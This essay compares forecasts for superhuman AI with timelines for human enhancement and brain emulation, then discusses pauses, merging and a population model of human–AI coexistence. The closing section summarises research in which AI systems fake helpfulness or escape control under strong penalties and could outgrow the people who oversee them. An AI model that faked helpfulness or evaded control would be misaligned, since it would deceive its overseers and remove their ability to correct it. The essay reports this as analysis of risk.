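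By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland was very unsure, giving a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and another 10 per cent chance that it would take until after October 2070. The update also specifies that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group had previously left this unclear.

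One of the group's methods is simple enough to check by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate until *u* reaches 20. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2 in August and that *u* − 1 was doubling every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

That gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting value. The automated coder arrives in spring 2030 if *u* was only 1.04 in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure. It arrives in spring 2027 if *u* was already 12 in November, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

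The group's newest forecast is much more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both predictions assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

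Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent.

They then extrapolated from the new figures in several ways, and most results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the methods rely on the same recent acceleration at one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up from all causes were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

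Naam also found that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts had implied, measured by the length of real research tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the move towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI down.

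The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), published a much slower forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it had. Because the median date splits that 80 per cent in half, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

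The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's report, and has since said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. The forecasts compare with the dates for enhancement as follows:

| What arrives | Forecast | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that companies prefer to all their human programmers | AI Futures, April 2026 | mid-2028 to mid-2030 | unclear |
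| The same | AI Futures, August 2026 | November 2027 to January 2030 | as fast as technically feasible |
| AI that companies prefer to the best human researchers | AI Futures, November 2026 | probably 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI better than a very good professional in every mainly non-physical job | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2047 or 2050 | arrives before 2100 |
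| Implants that enhance healthy people | none with good evidence | unknown | |
| Adults selected as embryos | a child conceived now | 20 years old in 2047 | |
| A generic human emulation | Schons | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | success with a very small brain |
| A human emulation | neuroscientists' median | 2125 | |

Under the fast forecasts, AI arrives about two decades before any enhanced child conceived today reaches adulthood. Under the slow forecast, a selected child conceived now would reach adulthood about when AGI arrives, but a few extra IQ points would hardly help her keep up with it. Greatly enhanced humans would come first only if AI arrived later than the panel's median forecast or someone stopped its development.

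### The cyborg horse

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a cyborg horse. Engineers could in principle build one that kept up with the fastest racing car. But they could not have done so with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, even if they had started 20 years earlier, so cars would have come first by a wide margin.

The comparison is most convincing when applied to merging with machines. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car would need a motor about as good as the car's and some way to connect it to a living animal. Similarly, a person who matched AI by merging with it would need AI as good as her competitors' and an interface that nobody yet knows how to build. The comparison fits emulation least well, because emulation doesn't obviously need clever AI. For that reason, it was not absurd of Robin Hanson to expect emulation to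 come first.

The argument is about whether advanced AI or enhanced humans would come first, not whether either is possible. The order depends partly on what people do because, unlike the horses that the Model T replaced, they can decide whether to build more powerful AI. If AI progress stalled, or governments halted it, enhancement could take 50 years and still come first.

The comparison is less useful for judging whether humans can stay in charge, since a jockey can steer a horse he could never outrun. But this works only because people have spent thousands of years breeding and training horses to obey their riders, and AI developers have had much less time to do the same with AI.

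### Using AI to speed up enhancement

The main reply is that advanced AI would make enhancement arrive sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The surveyed neuroscientists expect human emulation to take a century, but that would shrink to about ten years if neuroscience sped up tenfold. Kurzweil relies on a similar sequence, with human-level AI by 2029 and the microscopic robots in the following decade. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks AI will come first, but he expects people to catch up by joining it.

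Amodei thinks uploads are almost certainly possible, but probably not within his 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI. Schons also doubts that AI's gains would multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps and many of them involve handling brain tissue. Faster thinking would not shorten the time chemicals take to soak into the tissue.

The memo that priced an upload at $40,000 an hour also estimates how long these steps would take after AGI arrives. It assumes that AI can do all the tracing, programming and experimental design almost at once, which leaves three main jobs:

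- Researchers have to learn how synapses change. If they do this with neurons grown in dishes, the cells need one to three months to mature.
- They have to test the whole method on at least one mouse, which would take several more months. A scan destroys the brain, so if they left out an important molecule in a human scan, they could not go back for it.
- They have to process the human brain in about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each of which needs four or five days of treatment and imaging. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would take four times as many.

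The memo estimates a total time of six months with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, or more realistically over a year. This is far quicker than Amodei expects, mainly because the memo assumes superintelligent AI and a project with almost unlimited priority. The estimate is a rough calculation about machines and methods that don't exist, so the list of steps is more reliable than the total.

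Even six months is a long time if AI keeps improving at its recent rate. AI would help less with other kinds of enhancement. It might design a better implant in a week, but testing the implant could still mean following patients for five years. It might also work out how to make human eggs from skin cells, but the children would still need two decades to grow up.

If people rely on AI to speed up enhancement, there will be a period when advanced AI exists but enhanced humans don't. If people still controlled AI during that period, they could stop improving it and have it work on enhancement instead. If they had lost control, enhancement would probably come too late to help them regain it.

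### Halting, slowing or merging

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI research and development. They favour research on human enhancement but call it "no substitute" for a halt. The halt would have to last about 20 years for a child chosen through embryo selection to grow up, and about 20 to 70 years for human emulation to arrive on the dates Schons gives. If an international ban had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years (0.97²⁰) and a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50.

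Others want a pause for different reasons. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. They also fear that China could steal the method for training it. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Neither proposal depends on human enhancement, so a pause could achieve its purpose long before a selected child grew up.

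Amodei proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these. A slowdown would gain more time for enhancement the further away advanced AI is. Halving the rate of progress doubles the remaining time, so it would add 24 years if AI that outdoes top experts is 24 years away, but only one year if it is one year away, which is barely enough for a selected embryo to be born.

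Supporters of merging, such as Musk and Altman, want to build interfaces while AI continues to advance. A practical advantage is that companies can start without a treaty. But this approach requires implants for healthy people to work by the time AI becomes superhuman or soon after, and when they will arrive is harder to predict than for any other technology in the table.

### Living with faster machines

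People could also accept that AI will outpace them and try to keep control, or at least a secure place. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when such an arrangement could last. It treats AI systems as populations that reproduce when people or machines deploy more copies. Some of a system's actions help people but reduce its own reproduction, and the rest only help it spread. Occasionally a failure hits many copies at once, and people choose which ones to restore. If people mainly restore systems that have helped them, helpfulness makes an AI population more likely to recover from these failures, so natural selection can favour it even if no system cares about people.

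Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation and *c* the share of its reproduction that a system gives up by helping. Let *s* be how accurately people direct their support to helpful systems, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Finally, let *a* be the AI population's capacity to restore itself, divided by people's capacity to restore it. When people reward helpfulness only through restoration, natural selection favours a helpful share of actions equal to

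*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

In one set of simulations, *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2, and the human population keeps growing once AI is very abundant only if the helpful share is at least 0.32. If people judge perfectly and AI cannot restore itself, the formula gives a share of 0.5, which is enough. If people are right only 80 per cent of the time, it gives 0.2, which is too low. Even with perfect judgment, the share is too low once AI's capacity to restore itself exceeds a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, and it falls to zero when that ratio is a little over half.

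The outcome depends on whether AI still needs people. If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't wipe people out, because a shrinking human population restores fewer systems and the AI population collapses too. If AI can outgrow people without their help and the helpful share stays too low, the human population declines towards zero. Between these cases, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures, and humans came out ahead in 52 per cent of them.

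People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and, if everyone benefits equally, those who leave it to others do better. Penalties for unhelpful systems work only within a certain range. In an example where evaluators misjudge one system in ten, the penalty has to cut a system's reproduction by between 12 and 56 per cent. If it is weaker, selfish systems still spread fastest, and if it is much stronger, systems that fake helpfulness or escape control do. If people later lose the power to impose penalties, helpfulness declines unless they still reward it with their support.

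The model is theoretical, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that in practice companies largely decide which AI systems spread. It also leaves out human intelligence and enhancement. But it suggests that people could survive without matching AI, provided that AI still needs them and they can tell which systems help them. Even modest enhancement, or AI tools for checking other AI, might therefore be useful. In the example where AI cannot restore itself, raising people's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent would keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao recommend setting up good evaluation and rewards while AI still depends on people, so even those who accept being outpaced may not have long to prepare.
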